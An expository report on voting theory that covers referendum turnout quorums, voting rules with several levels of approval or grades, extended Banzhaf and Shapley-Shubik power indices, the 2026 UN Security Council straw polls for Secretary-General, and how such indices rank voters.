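Without a quorum, expected turnout is 50 percent. With a quorum of 40 percent, the status quo party stops mobilising its voters and expected turnout falls to 35 percent. Herrera and Mattozzi call this the quorum paradox, in which expected turnout would exceed the quorum only if the quorum were not imposed. The zero turnout in the last row depends on the assumption that nobody votes without being mobilised.

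In this model, a quorum does not always favour the status quo. With a quorum of 25 percent, the reform party has no opposition at the polls and mobilises about 62 percent of its supporters. It wins if at least 41 percent of citizens support the reform, so a reform can pass even if most citizens oppose it.

Herrera and Mattozzi suggest keeping the participation quorum but setting it much lower. For a target turnout of q, the quorum in their example should be (2q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q))/4, which is always less than half the target. For a target of 40 percent, the quorum should be about 12 percent.

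Latvia lowers the quorum in another way, setting it for most referendums at half the number of people who voted in the last parliamentary election, according to *Referendums in Europe*, a survey of national rules. If the same people would normally vote in the referendum, a boycott works only when more than half of them oppose the proposal, in which case they could also defeat it by voting no. Opponents still gain from a boycott if some of the other voters stay at home for unrelated reasons.

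The two models give different results for approval quorums. In an earlier version of their paper, Herrera and Mattozzi find that participation and approval quorums always lead to the same equilibria. Once the status quo party stops mobilising, every vote cast is a yes vote, so turnout equals the number of yes votes. Maniquet and Morelli acknowledge that the advantage of approval quorums disappears if parties' efforts determine who votes. So which quorum is better depends partly on how many opponents would vote without encouragement from a party.

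### A laboratory test

Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2019), in *What are the best quorum rules?*, tested several quorums with 216 students at the University of Heidelberg. The students voted in groups of nine over 48 rounds. In each round, the computer assigned each student to the side of change or the status quo, and the student stated the most they would pay to vote, from 0 to 100 points. The computer then drew a random cost in the same range, and the student voted if the cost was no higher than the stated amount. Members of the winning side received 425 points. Everyone who voted received another 25, to represent the satisfaction some people get from doing their civic duty.

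Some rounds had no quorum. The others had a participation quorum of four, an approval quorum of three, or a rejection quorum, under which four no votes defeated the proposal. The table shows the average amounts students offered, which approximately equal their chances of voting in percent.

| | No quorum | Participation | Approval | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow majority for change expected: status quo side | 46 | 25 | 43 | 61 |
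| Narrow majority for change expected: change side | 67 | 69 | 69 | 53 |
| Clear majority for the status quo expected: status quo side | 66 | 39 | 58 | 63 |
| Clear majority for the status quo expected: change side | 31 | 40 | 33 | 27 |

The participation quorum strongly discouraged supporters of the status quo from voting, as the theory predicts. It was also the only quorum that significantly increased outright boycotts, in which a student offered nothing. The approval quorum had much less effect, and reduced voting among status quo supporters mainly when they expected to be in the majority.

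Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues then calculated the chance that the status quo would win in groups with a known split of preferences.

| Supporters of the status quo and of change | No quorum | Change with a participation quorum | With an approval quorum | With a rejection quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 3 | 89% | −5 | +4 | +7 |
| 5 and 4 | 66% | −5 | +4 | +15 |
| 4 and 5 | 34% | +4 | +4 | +18 |
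| 3 and 6 | 11% | +11 | +4 | +9 |

The changes are in percentage points. Even without a quorum, the smaller side won about a third of the close votes because some members of the larger side did not vote. The participation quorum made a win by the smaller side more likely for every split of preferences. The approval quorum gave the status quo the same small advantage each time, and the rejection quorum gave it a larger one.

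One person's vote often decides whether a group of nine meets its quorum, unlike in a national electorate. The finding on approval quorums also depends on the 25 points for voting. In an earlier experiment without this reward, by the same researchers, the approval quorum also reduced turnout and increased boycotts. The result for participation quorums is more robust. It appeared in both experiments and in a study by two of the researchers that covered referendums in EU countries from 1970 to 2007. That study found no such effect for approval quorums.

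### The case for a quorum

Defenders of quorums argue that a referendum with low turnout lacks legitimacy, that an active minority could impose its will on a passive majority, and that some decisions, such as those on sovereignty or the rights of linguistic minorities, need broad agreement. Maniquet and Morelli add that the people who propose a reform have had time to work out what they would gain from it, while citizens who now seem indifferent might oppose it if they knew more. These concerns are especially relevant in Italy, where a referendum can repeal a law that an elected parliament has passed.

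These are good reasons for some threshold, but weaker ones for a participation quorum. A participation quorum uses turnout to judge whether citizens care about the question, but opponents who care enough to defeat the proposal may do so by staying at home. An approval quorum protects a passive majority more reliably, because the proposal needs a minimum number of yes votes whatever its opponents do. If the aim is to protect a minority, a rejection quorum lets its members block a change by voting against it. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues recommend an approval or a rejection quorum, depending on the aim.

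The Taiwanese result is harder to judge. Critics can object that the proposal failed despite winning 74 percent of the votes. Defenders can answer that nearly four in five electors did not vote for it, and that the rule is meant to require more than a majority of those who turn out. An approval quorum lets people on both sides vote without harming their own cause, but they can still disagree about how much support a change should need.

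After the Brexit referendum of 2016, a petition with more than 2.5 million signatures called for a second vote with, among other conditions, a participation quorum of 75 percent. Under that condition, any group larger than a quarter of the electorate could have blocked a decision by staying at home.

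## Committees that give grades, and the polls for UN Secretary-General

Examiners, reviewers and prize juries often give grades instead of voting yes or no. Grades are ordered, so they avoid the problem that arises with turnout requirements, where staying away can be better or worse for a proposal than voting no. But there may be more than three grades, and the result may itself be a grade. The UN Security Council uses polls with a three-level scale to gauge support for candidates for Secretary-General, and held ten of them between July and November 2026.

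### Levels of approval and levels of outcome

A (j,k) game is a voting rule with j ordered levels of approval for each voter and k ordered possible outcomes. Josep Freixas and William Zwicker introduced the model, which treats abstention as one of the levels. Kurz, Moyouwou and Touyem (2020), in *Axiomatizations for the Shapley-Shubik power index for games*, number the levels from 0 to j − 1 and the outcomes from 0 to k − 1. The outcome is 0 if all voters choose the lowest level and k − 1 if all choose the highest, and it never falls when some voters raise their votes and none lower theirs. A binary game is a (2,2) game, and a ternary game is a (3,2) game.

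*Generalized roll-call model for the Shapley-Shubik index* (Kurz, 2016) gives two examples from education. A university that combines three letter grades into one final letter, all on a five-letter scale, uses a (5,5) game. In Bavaria, a pupil may enter the most academic type of secondary school without a test if the grades in three subjects add up to at most 7. Grades run from 1 (the best) to 6, so this is a (6,2) game in which subjects take the place of voters. Of the 216 possible grade combinations, 35 meet the condition. A 6 in any subject rules the pupil out, because the total is then at least 8.

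Lindner (2002) explains that each voter in a weighted (j,k) game has j weights, one for each level. The weights of the levels the voters choose are added up, and quotas determine which outcome each total produces. A pass-or-fail rule needs one quota. For the general case, *Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces* (2013) reports that there are several competing definitions of a weighted game and that none is completely satisfactory.

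### An examining board with four grades

Suppose that three examiners each grade a candidate as excellent, good, fair or poor, and the board then passes or fails the candidate. This is a (4,2) game with 4³ = 64 profiles. The board could use any of these rules:

- **Points:** the grades are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the candidate needs 5.
- **Points with a penalty:** the same, except that a poor grade subtracts 2 points.
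- **Majority:** at least two examiners must give a grade of good or better.

For any one examiner, the other two can give 16 combinations of grades. For each step down in this examiner's grade, the table shows the number of combinations in which the result changes from a pass to a fail.

| | Points | Points with a penalty | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent to good | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Good to fair | 4 | 2 | 8 |
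| Fair to poor | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Penrose measure | 10/16 | 9/16 | 8/16 |
| Power to act | 32/64 | 23/64 | 32/64 |

Under the majority rule, only the step from good to fair affects the result, so the examiners effectively vote yes or no. Under the points rule, every step matters in some combinations of grades, so an examiner is decisive more often.

The points and majority rules give different results for only six of the 64 profiles. The three profiles with one excellent and two fair grades pass only on points, and the three with two good grades and one poor pass only by majority. The points rule lets one examiner's excellent grade make up for two fair ones, while a yes or no vote cannot record how strongly an examiner favors a candidate.

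The penalty turns a poor grade into a veto, because two excellent grades and a poor one now give only 4 points. Most of an examiner's power then lies in the choice between fair and poor. The penalty changes only the weight of the lowest grade, much as the Security Council's rule gives a permanent member's "no" vote a weight of −6.

### How many rules treat all voters alike

If a binary game treats all voters alike, only the number of yes votes matters. With n voters, the rule is then a quota between 1 and n, so there are exactly n such rules. *Enumeration of weighted games with minimum and an analysis of voting power* (2013) traces this count to Kenneth May.

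When voters can abstain, the number of yes votes needed to pass a proposal can depend on how many abstain. Let *Q*(*a*) be the number needed when *a* voters abstain. If the proposal fails even when all the other voters vote yes, let *Q*(*a*) be one more than the number of those other voters.

Each further abstention either leaves Q, the number of yes votes needed, unchanged or lowers it by one. Q cannot rise, because replacing a no vote with an abstention cannot hurt the proposal. It can fall by at most one, because replacing a yes vote with an abstention cannot help the proposal.

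We can count the rules by tracking Q as abstentions are replaced with votes one at a time. When everyone abstains, Q is 0 if the proposal passes and 1 if it fails. At each of the n steps, Q stays the same or rises by one, so there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible sequences. Two are not allowed, because one passes a proposal that everybody opposes and the other rejects a proposal that everybody supports. This leaves 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 rules.

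| Voters | Binary rules | Ternary rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 14 |
| 9 | 9 | 1,022 |
| 20 | 20 | 2,097,150 |

The one-voter case is easy to check, since the rule requires either a yes or at least an abstention. Freixas and Zwicker (2009), in *Anonymous yes-no voting with abstention and multiple levels of approval*, classify the ternary rules by quota functions of this kind. They conclude that the set of rules with three or more levels remains "large and varied" even when all voters have the same role.

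For three voters, six of the 14 rules agree with simple majority whenever nobody abstains. The table shows how many yes votes each requires. A dash means the proposal cannot pass.

| The proposal passes with | No abstentions | One | Two | Three | Passing profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two yes votes | 2 | 2 | – | – | 7 of 27 |
| More yes than no votes | 2 | 2 | 1 | – | 10 of 27 |
| More yes than no votes, or only abstentions | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11 of 27 |
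| At least one yes vote, and no more no than yes votes | 2 | 1 | 1 | – | 16 of 27 |
| No more no than yes votes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 17 of 27 |
| At most one no vote | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 of 27 |

All six rules have a power to act of 1/2 in the binary game, but with three equally likely options their power to act ranges from 26 to 74 percent. The Penrose measure is 4/9 for the first rule, under which an abstention works as a no, and for the last, under which it works as a yes. It is 5/9 for the other four. Birkmeier and colleagues find it unacceptable to pass a proposal on abstentions alone, an objection that rules out three of the six rules and seven of the full 14.

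### What the variety offers a designer

People who write committee rules usually decide how many yes votes are needed and give less thought to abstentions. In a committee of nine, 252 ternary rules agree with simple majority when everyone votes yes or no. The debate about the Bundesrat was over whether a majority rule should count abstentions as no votes or ignore them, but many rules lie between these two.

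For example, the nine members could require more yes than no votes and at least three yes votes. A motion would then need 5 yes votes with no abstentions, 4 with two or three, and 3 with four to six. Routine business could continue when several members abstain, but one or two supporters could not carry a motion alone. Freixas and Zwicker likewise suggest in *Anonymous voting games with multiple levels of approval* that the general theory offers attractive alternatives to existing rules, and Zwicker notes that real voting bodies already use several rules of this kind.

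The condition on Q excludes participation quorums, such as the referendum's requirement that 50 of 100 citizens take part. A proposal needs 26 yes votes if 50 people stay at home but cannot pass if 51 do, so an additional abstention raises the number needed.

Most of the possible rules would be hard to explain to the people who use them, and most cannot be expressed with weights. If each combination of yes and no totals is a point on a grid, a weighted rule separates the passing points from the failing ones with a straight line. Twenty voters produce 231 points, which a line can divide in at most 53,132 ways, counting the choice of which side passes. At least 97 percent of the 2,097,150 rules therefore have no weights. For these rules, a designer would have to state the number of yes votes required for each number of abstentions, or find a description in words.

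More rules are possible when there are more grades. Three examiners choosing among four grades have 64 possible pass-or-fail rules that treat them alike. With three grades there are 14 such rules, and with two there are three. Freixas and Zwicker mention a surprising symmetry in such counts. One symmetry is that n voters with j grades have as many rules as j − 1 voters with n + 1 grades. For example, three voters with three grades and two voters with four grades both have 14.

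This can be seen by drawing a row of boxes for each voter, with one box for each level their vote is above the lowest, and putting the longest rows at the top. If each column is read as a voter instead, the same drawing represents votes by j − 1 voters with n + 1 levels. Raising a vote adds boxes in either reading, so every rule for one committee corresponds to a rule for the other.

### Counting decisive positions with several levels

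The Banzhaf count for a (j,k) game is the number of profiles in which the outcome falls when the voter lowers their vote by one level. *Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces* divides this count by jⁿ⁻¹(k − 1), which gives the Penrose measure when the outcome is pass or fail. The paper calls this scaling debatable. A fall of two outcome levels counts only once, so an examiner who alone decides between the best and the worst of three outcomes scores only 1/2.

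Whether a measure counts a voter's chances to turn a fail into a pass or a pass into a fail matters more than it does in a binary game, where each chance of one kind corresponds to a chance of the other. Das (2009), in *Criticality in Games with Multiple Levels of Approval*, shows that this correspondence no longer holds with more levels. In one example, a voter has ten levels to choose from and, given the other votes, the top four pass the proposal and the rest defeat it. If only the lowest level counts as a no, the voter can rescue the proposal by switching away from that one level, but can defeat it by switching to no from any of four.

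Kurz gives the example of an examining board that uses four grades. The candidate passes only if the first examiner gives a grade of at least fair, the second at least good, and the third excellent.

| | First examiner | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of the others' grades that make the examiner decisive | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Profiles where a lower grade would turn a pass into a fail | 6 | 6 | 6 |
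| Profiles where a higher grade would turn a fail into a pass | 2 | 6 | 18 |

Each of the three examiners can veto all six passing profiles, so they are equally able to defeat a passing candidate. By the third count, however, the third examiner is nine times as powerful as the first. The count in the first row avoids this problem because it leaves out the examiner's own grade. It also agrees with the count of single downward steps, so it is the natural extension of the Penrose measure to pass-or-fail rules.

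### Calling the roll

In the original description of the Shapley-Shubik index, voters line up in random order and all say yes. With several levels of approval, each voter in the line declares a randomly chosen level. The pivotal voter is the first whose declaration fixes the outcome, whatever the remaining voters do. A voter's index is the probability of being pivotal when all orders and all profiles are equally likely.

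*Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces* works this out for a ternary game with three voters. A proposal passes if A votes yes and B and C do not both vote no. If nobody abstains, this is the same rule as in the committee [3; 2, 1, 1] from the beginning of this report. The table shows how often each voter settles the outcome over the 27 profiles in each order.

| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
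| A, B, C | 18 | 6 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 24 | 0 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 24 | 0 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 24 | 3 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 24 | 3 | 0 |

With the order A, B, C, the proposal fails at A's vote in the 18 profiles where A abstains or votes no. A votes yes in the other nine. In six of these, B votes yes or abstains, which ensures that the proposal passes. In the remaining three, B votes no and C's vote decides the outcome.

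Over all six orders, A settles the outcome in 132 of 162 cases and B and C in 15 each. The index is therefore 22/27 (about 81 percent) for A and 5/54 (about 9 percent) each for B and C, compared with 2/3 and 1/6 each in the binary game. The Banzhaf counts are 8, 1 and 1, compared with 3, 1 and 1 in the binary game. A gains by both measures because A's abstention stops a proposal, while an abstention by B or C helps it.

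These values depend on how often voters abstain. In a binary game, the Shapley-Shubik index has the advantage that it does not depend on the probability of a yes, provided that probability is the same for every voter and the votes are independent. Kurz proves this directly and shows that it also holds for some kinds of dependent votes, but not in general for games with more levels. In the example, A's index is 0.67 if nobody abstains, 0.72 if each voter abstains a tenth of the time and 0.81 if each does so a third of the time, with yes and no otherwise equally likely.

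The four-grade board has the same weakness. Its indices are 5/32, 10/32 and 17/32, so the third examiner, who has the strictest requirement, has more than half of the power. Yet each examiner's grade can only meet or miss their requirement, and a binary game in which all three must vote yes would give each of them 1/3. The indices differ because a random grade misses the third examiner's requirement three times in four and the first examiner's only one time in four. If all three examiners' grades were equally likely to meet their requirements, each examiner would again have 1/3.

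If there are more than two outcomes, several voters can share in deciding the result. Kurz, Moyouwou and Touyem describe a game that two examiners could use to give a candidate a fail, a pass or a distinction. Either examiner can award a distinction by giving the top grade. Otherwise, the candidate passes if the second examiner gives the middle grade and fails if that examiner gives the lowest.

Suppose the second examiner goes first and gives the middle grade. The candidate can no longer fail, but the first examiner still decides whether to award a distinction. Each examiner settles one of the two questions, so each gets half the credit. Averaged over both orders and all nine profiles, the index is 5/12 for the first examiner and 7/12 for the second. The second examiner's index is higher because the first examiner's middle grade has the same effect as the lowest one.

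### Power given that a voter takes a side

Several extensions of the Shapley-Shubik index differ in how they treat a voter who abstains. The roll-call index credits a voter for settling the outcome by abstaining. Friedman and Parker (2018), in *The conditional Shapley–Shubik measure for ternary voting games*, instead measure a voter's power as the probability of being pivotal given that the voter does not abstain.

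In the committee of A, B and C, with all three options equally likely, A settles the outcome 26 times in 27 when abstaining, but only 20 times in 27 on average when voting yes or no. A's power is therefore 20/27 under the conditional measure, down from 22/27. The values for B and C stay at 5/54 each, so the three values no longer add up to one.

Friedman and Parker's version is suited to measuring how much a voter gains by taking a side, but less suited to comparing voters whose abstentions have different effects. A can stop a proposal by voting no or by abstaining, but the conditional measure counts only the no vote. The roll-call index counts both, but it depends more directly on how often A is assumed to abstain.

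### Votes on a continuous scale

A committee that sets a tax rate or a budget can choose from so many values that a continuous scale is the simpler model. Each voter names a number between 0 and 1, and the rule combines these numbers into a result, also between 0 and 1. The result must be 0 if everyone names 0 and 1 if everyone names 1, and it must never fall when voters raise their numbers. Such a rule is the limit of (j,k) games as j and k grow.

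A voter's extended roll-call index is the average amount by which their declaration narrows the range of results still possible. At the start, any result from 0 to 1 may be possible, and after the last declaration only one remains.

The council in the earlier example has members with 48, 37 and 15 percent of the votes but equal power under simple majority. If it instead adopts the weighted average of the members' numbers, their power indices are exactly 0.48, 0.37 and 0.15. The largest member's vote, for example, narrows the range of possible results by 0.48, whatever number that member chooses and whenever they vote. Kurz proves that the indices equal the weights for all weighted averages, including those that first transform each vote by a continuous increasing function running from 0 to 1.

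So weight and power differ in the binary game because the threshold makes some differences in weight irrelevant. Other continuous rules do not give such simple indices. For example, if the result is the product of the first voter's number, the square of the second's and the cube of the third's, the indices are 35/144, 50/144 and 59/144.

*An Axiomatization of the Shapley-Shubik Index for Interval Decisions* (Kurz, Moyouwou and Touyem, 2019) shows that the indices for binary and (j,k) games are special cases of the continuous one. This does not mean that all continuous votes are equally likely in practice. Voters may also exaggerate. Under a weighted average, a member who wants a result of 0.6 and expects the others to pull it lower has reason to name a number above 0.6. If the committee uses the median instead, a member cannot bring the result closer to their preferred value by exaggerating.

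### Ten polls on the next Secretary-General

Under Article 97 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council. The Council first tests the candidates' support in informal polls. In these polls, described in What's In Blue's *First Security Council Straw Poll on UN Secretary-General Candidates* (2026), each of the fifteen members receives one ballot per candidate and marks it "encouraged", "discouraged" or "no opinion expressed". The Council keeps no official record and does not publish the results, but they usually leak.

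To be recommended, a candidate needs at least nine members in favour and no permanent member against, as with a resolution. If a poll were binding, the vote on each candidate would therefore be the ternary game that describes the Council's practice, with "no opinion" as the abstention.

Rebeca Grynspan, a former vice president of Costa Rica who heads the UN's trade and development body, led the first poll on 30 July. Politis' *Grynspan and Rodrigues-Birkett Lead Early Race for UN Top Job* gives her full result. In August she fell behind Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Guyana's UN ambassador, by seven favourable votes to eight, but regained the lead in September, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 3rd straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026).

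The ballots did not distinguish permanent from elected members until the sixth round, on 16 October, when the Council introduced colour-coded ballots. ABC News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026) reported that none of the seven candidates had the support of all five permanent members. The word "required" in the headline repeats the old mistake about the Council's rule, because a candidate does not need the support of a permanent member that expresses no opinion.

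After new candidates joined, the Council returned to identical ballots for two rounds, and Grynspan's support rose to eleven and then twelve (Xinhua, *UN Security Council holds 7th straw poll on secretary-general candidates*, 2026; *Security Council holds 8th straw poll on candidates for next UN chief*, 2026). The ninth round used coloured ballots again and showed that two of her four opponents were permanent members (The Straits Times, *Two veto-wielding powers reject Costa Rica’s Grynspan as UN chief in poll*, 2026). She still faced permanent-member opposition in the tenth round, on 30 November (Xinhua, *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates*, 2026).

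The table gives Grynspan's leaked results. Where a report omits the number with no opinion, it is the remainder of the fifteen votes.

| Round | Encouraged | Discouraged | No opinion | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 30 July | 10 | 1 | 4 | unknown |
| 3rd, 18 September | 9 | 5 | 1 | unknown |
| 7th, 30 October | 11 | 4 | 0 | unknown |
| 8th, 5 November | 12 | 3 | 0 | unknown |
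| 9th, 20 November | 10 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 10th, 30 November | 11 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

In the tenth round, Grynspan had two more favourable votes than she needed, but two permanent members opposed her, and either could block her alone. Neither was decisive, because if one had changed its vote, the other would still have blocked her. She would have met the conditions for a recommendation only if both had moved at least to "no opinion". Her closest rivals had eight favourable votes each, too few for a recommendation, so no candidate met the conditions.

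### Why the polls fit the model only in part

A (j,k) game turns a profile of votes into an outcome, but a poll only gives members and candidates information they can act on. Macky Sall, a former president of Senegal, withdrew the day after the sixth round. *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution in race* (Massoud, 2026) reports that after the ninth round the US ambassador called on candidates without enough support to "step aside". A member may therefore discourage a candidate to win concessions or prompt a withdrawal, and then let the same candidate through in the formal vote.

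When all members use identical ballots, the published totals do not show what the outcome would have been, because only permanent members have a veto and the totals do not separate their votes from those of elected members. In the eighth round, three members discouraged Grynspan. Of the 455 possible groups of three members, 120 contain no permanent member, and in those cases she would have met the conditions. In the other 335, she would have faced at least one veto.

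The candidates also compete for one post, although each has a separate ballot. A member who finds two candidates acceptable may therefore discourage one to help the other. Two candidates could also both meet the conditions in the same poll, and the Council would then have to choose between them, a step that a pass-or-fail game for each candidate leaves out.

Finally, members vote repeatedly and learn from earlier rounds. Four members expressed no opinion on Grynspan in July, but every member expressed one in the seventh, eighth and tenth rounds. Some may have formed an opinion, while others may have waited to see who had a chance before revealing theirs. A model with a fixed abstention rate and independent votes cannot distinguish these explanations. It also leaves out the deadline of 31 December 2026, when António Guterres's term ends. After the ninth round, diplomats quoted by The Straits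 Times warned that the UN could be left without a leader.

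## Three-voter committees that test how voters are ranked

People often measure voting power to find out which voters have more influence than others. Freixas (2011), in *Ordinal equivalence of power indices*, argues that this ranking usually matters more in politics than the exact values. In a weighted binary game, a voter with more weight never has less power, and the main indices rank the voters in the same way. Three-voter committees are enough to show how much of this still holds when voters can abstain.

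### What weights guarantee with two options

Suppose that P has at least as much weight as R in a weighted binary game. Whenever the other votes make R decisive, P becomes decisive if the two exchange places, with R casting the vote that P had cast. If that vote was no, P's weight is enough to reach the quota because R's was. If it was yes, the proposal fails without P's yes, because R contributes no more weight than P did. Each case in which R is decisive thus gives a case in which P is decisive, and no two cases for R give the same case for P.

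The argument works for every quota. Changing the quota can create or remove ties between voters, but it cannot reverse their order.

The Shapley-Shubik index ranks the voters of a weighted binary game in the same order as the Banzhaf index, but some other indices do not. In the committee [5; 3, 2, 1, 1, 1], the Deegan-Packel index, which Abe used for the Security Council, gives 0.15 to the voter with two votes and 0.18 to each voter with one, because each one-vote voter belongs to more of the minimal winning coalitions. Freixas suggests that this kind of reversal may be a reason to discard an index.

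### A ranking that reverses when the quota rises

Freixas and Lucchetti describe a ternary committee in which A and B each add one by voting yes, and C subtracts two by voting no. All other choices count as zero. With a quota of one, a proposal passes if A or B votes yes and C does not vote no. With a quota of two, it passes only if both A and B vote yes and C does not vote no.

For each voter, the table shows how many of the nine combinations of the other two votes make that voter decisive, and the roll-call version of the Shapley-Shubik index.

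| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota 1: decisive combinations | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Quota 2: decisive combinations | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Quota 1: Shapley-Shubik index | 7/27 | 7/27 | 13/27 |
| Quota 2: Shapley-Shubik index | 11/27 | 11/27 | 5/27 |

Under both indices, raising the quota from one to two reverses the order of the voters, although the weights stay the same. C goes from the most powerful voter to the least powerful.

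With a quota of one, A and B can replace each other, but nobody can replace C. With a quota of two, the proposal needs all three voters. A and B must each vote yes, which each does one time in three, while C only has to avoid voting no, which happens two times in three. C is decisive only when A and B both vote yes, while A is decisive when B votes yes and C does not vote no.

If nobody abstained, C would have a Penrose measure of 3/4 and A and B 1/4 each with a quota of one, and all three would have 1/4 with a quota of two. Abstention turns this tie into a lead for A and B. With t, y and q as in the Security Council formulas (the probabilities of abstaining, of voting yes and of not voting no), the Penrose measures are:

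| | A and B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Quota 1 | q² | 1 − q² |
| Quota 2 | yq | y² |

With a quota of two, A and B are ahead of C at any positive abstention rate t. With a quota of one, C is ahead only while t is below √2 − 1, or about 41 percent. The reversal therefore does not require yes, no and abstention to be equally likely, but it disappears once t reaches that threshold.

The exchange argument fails because A and C now differ in more than one weight. A's vote changes the total by one between abstention and yes, and C's changes it by two between no and abstention. C's larger effect on the total does not make C more powerful under every quota.

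### Preventing action and initiating action

James Coleman proposed two measures for individual voters besides the power to act. A voter's power to prevent action is the share of passing profiles that the voter could make fail. This is the blocking power used above for the Security Council. A voter's power to initiate action is the share of failing profiles that the voter could make pass.

In a binary game, the power to prevent and the power to initiate rank voters as the Banzhaf index does. Whenever the other votes make a voter decisive, the proposal passes if that voter says yes and fails if that voter says no. Both measures therefore start from the same count of decisive combinations. In the committee [3; 2, 1, 1], the counts are 3, 1 and 1. Three profiles pass and five fail, so dividing the counts by three gives a power to prevent of 1, 1/3 and 1/3, and dividing them by five gives a power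 to initiate of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

Freixas and Palacios show that this proportionality fails in ternary games. Their example is equivalent to a committee in which D has three votes, E two and F one. A yes adds the voter's votes to the total and a no subtracts them. A proposal passes if the total is at least three, which happens in six of the 27 profiles.

| | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome changes between yes and abstention | 4 | 2 | 1 |
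| Outcome changes between abstention and no | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Banzhaf count | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Passing profiles the voter could defeat | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Failing profiles the voter could rescue | 9 | 6 | 3 |

Each combination of the other votes now belongs to three complete profiles, one for each choice the voter can make. If the outcome changes between yes and abstention, one of the three profiles passes and two fail. If it changes between abstention and no, two pass and one fails. The first row of the table therefore counts once towards preventing and twice towards initiating, and the second row does the opposite. For D, this gives 4 + 2 × 1 = 6 for preventing and 2 × 4 + 1 = 9 for initiating.

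D and E can each defeat any proposal that would otherwise pass, so they have the same power to prevent action. D has more power than E only to initiate action. In the committee of A, B and C with a quota of one, the two measures rank the voters in opposite orders. A, B and C have counts of 4, 4 and 10 for preventing action, and 8, 8 and 5 for initiating it.

The three measures stay proportional if an abstention works as a no for everybody, as in the Bundesrat, because changing an abstention to a no then never affects the outcome. They are not proportional in the Security Council. If each member is equally likely to vote yes, abstain or vote no, a permanent member has 2.0 times the Penrose measure of an elected member, 2.8 times the power to prevent action, and 1.7 times the power to initiate it. In the binary model, all three ratios are 10.1.

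### Comparing voters without counting

Two voters can also be ranked by swapping their votes. In a binary game, P is at least as influential as R if, with the other votes fixed, any proposal that passes with R voting yes and P voting no also passes with P voting yes and R voting no. John Isbell introduced this influence relation in 1958. It ranks every pair of voters in a weighted binary game, but not in every binary game. In Freixas's example, the United States legislative system, a senator and a member of the House cannot be ranked because neither can supply a vote missing in the other's chamber.

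In *Voters' power in voting games with abstention* (2008), Tchantcho, Diffo Lambo and colleagues extended the relation to ternary games. P must now do at least as well as R in three comparisons. In each, P and R start with the same vote and only one of them raises it: from abstention to yes, from no to abstention, or from no to yes.

The table applies this to A and C with a quota of one.

| Both start with, and one switches to | Result if A switches | Result if C switches |
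|---|---|---|
| Abstention, yes | passes | passes only if B votes yes |
| No, abstention | fails | passes only if B votes yes |
| No, yes | fails | passes only if B votes yes |

A is ahead of C in the first comparison and behind C in the other two, so the influence relation does not rank them, even though the committee is weighted. With a quota of two, A is ahead in the first comparison and ties with C in the other two, so A ranks above C.

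Pongou, Tchantcho and Diffo Lambo (2009) found, in *Political Influence in Multi-Choice Institutions*, that a single comparison, used separately from the other two, can put voters in a cycle in which A is ahead of B, B is ahead of C, and C is ahead of A. They call this the paradox of power because it resembles Condorcet's paradox, in which majority votes between three alternatives form a cycle.

Their examples have five or seven voters, but three are enough. Suppose that K, L and M decide by simple majority, and a proposal fails if all three abstain. If one votes yes, one votes no and the third abstains, K wins against L, L wins against M, and M wins against K.

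If voters are ranked by the effect of changing their vote from no to yes, K ranks above L, because K's side wins when the two vote opposite ways and M abstains. Similarly, L ranks above M, and M ranks above K. The cycle reverses for a change from abstention to yes. When M votes no and the remaining voter abstains, L can pass the proposal by voting yes but K cannot, so L ranks above K. A change from no to abstention also gives the reversed cycle.

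Such a cycle is impossible in a binary game. If K is ahead of L and L is ahead of M, two exchanges of votes show that K must be at least level with M. In the ternary committee, these exchanges cover only the cases where L votes yes or no, and M beats K when L abstains. Pongou and colleagues likewise attribute the cycles to comparisons that include only some of the available votes.

The full influence relation avoids cycles by requiring a voter to do at least as well in all three comparisons, but it therefore does not rank any two of K, L and M. Their Penrose measures are all 5/9 because their positions in the rule are equivalent. A numerical index can also rank voters who form a cycle. In the five-voter example by Pongou and colleagues that compares abstention with yes, the three voters in the cycle have decisive counts of 32, 21 and 20.

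### When the indices must agree

Diffo Lambo and Moulen (2002) proved in *Ordinal equivalence of power notions in voting games* that, for binary games, the influence relation, the Banzhaf index and the Shapley-Shubik index rank voters in the same order if and only if the game is swap-robust. A game is swap-robust if, whenever two passing groups exchange one member each, at least one of them still passes. All weighted binary games meet this exchange condition, but Hong Kong's legislature does not.

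Tchantcho and colleagues obtained a similar result for ternary games that satisfy weak equitability, which restricts how the roles of two voters can differ once their votes move closer together. Parker (2012), in *The influence relation for ternary voting games*, showed that this property is unnecessary. If the influence relation ranks every pair of voters in a ternary game, both indices rank the voters in the same order.

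The Banzhaf index ranks P at least as high as R whenever P is at least as influential as R. A voter's decisive count is the number of passing profiles in which the voter says yes, minus the number in which the voter says no. If a profile passes with R voting yes, it still passes after P and R exchange votes, and P now votes yes. So at least as many profiles pass with P voting yes as with R voting yes. The same exchange shows that no more profiles pass with P voting no than with R voting no, so P's decisive count is at least as high as R's.

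The exchange also leaves the probability of a profile unchanged if both voters have the same abstention rate. So if the influence relation ranks one voter above another, changing this common rate never reverses their order. The relation ranks permanent members of the Security Council above elected members, so they stay ahead at every rate, although the ratio between their measures varies from 10.1 to 2.0. With a quota of one, the relation does not rank A and C, and their order by the Penrose measure reverses at an abstention rate of 41 percent.

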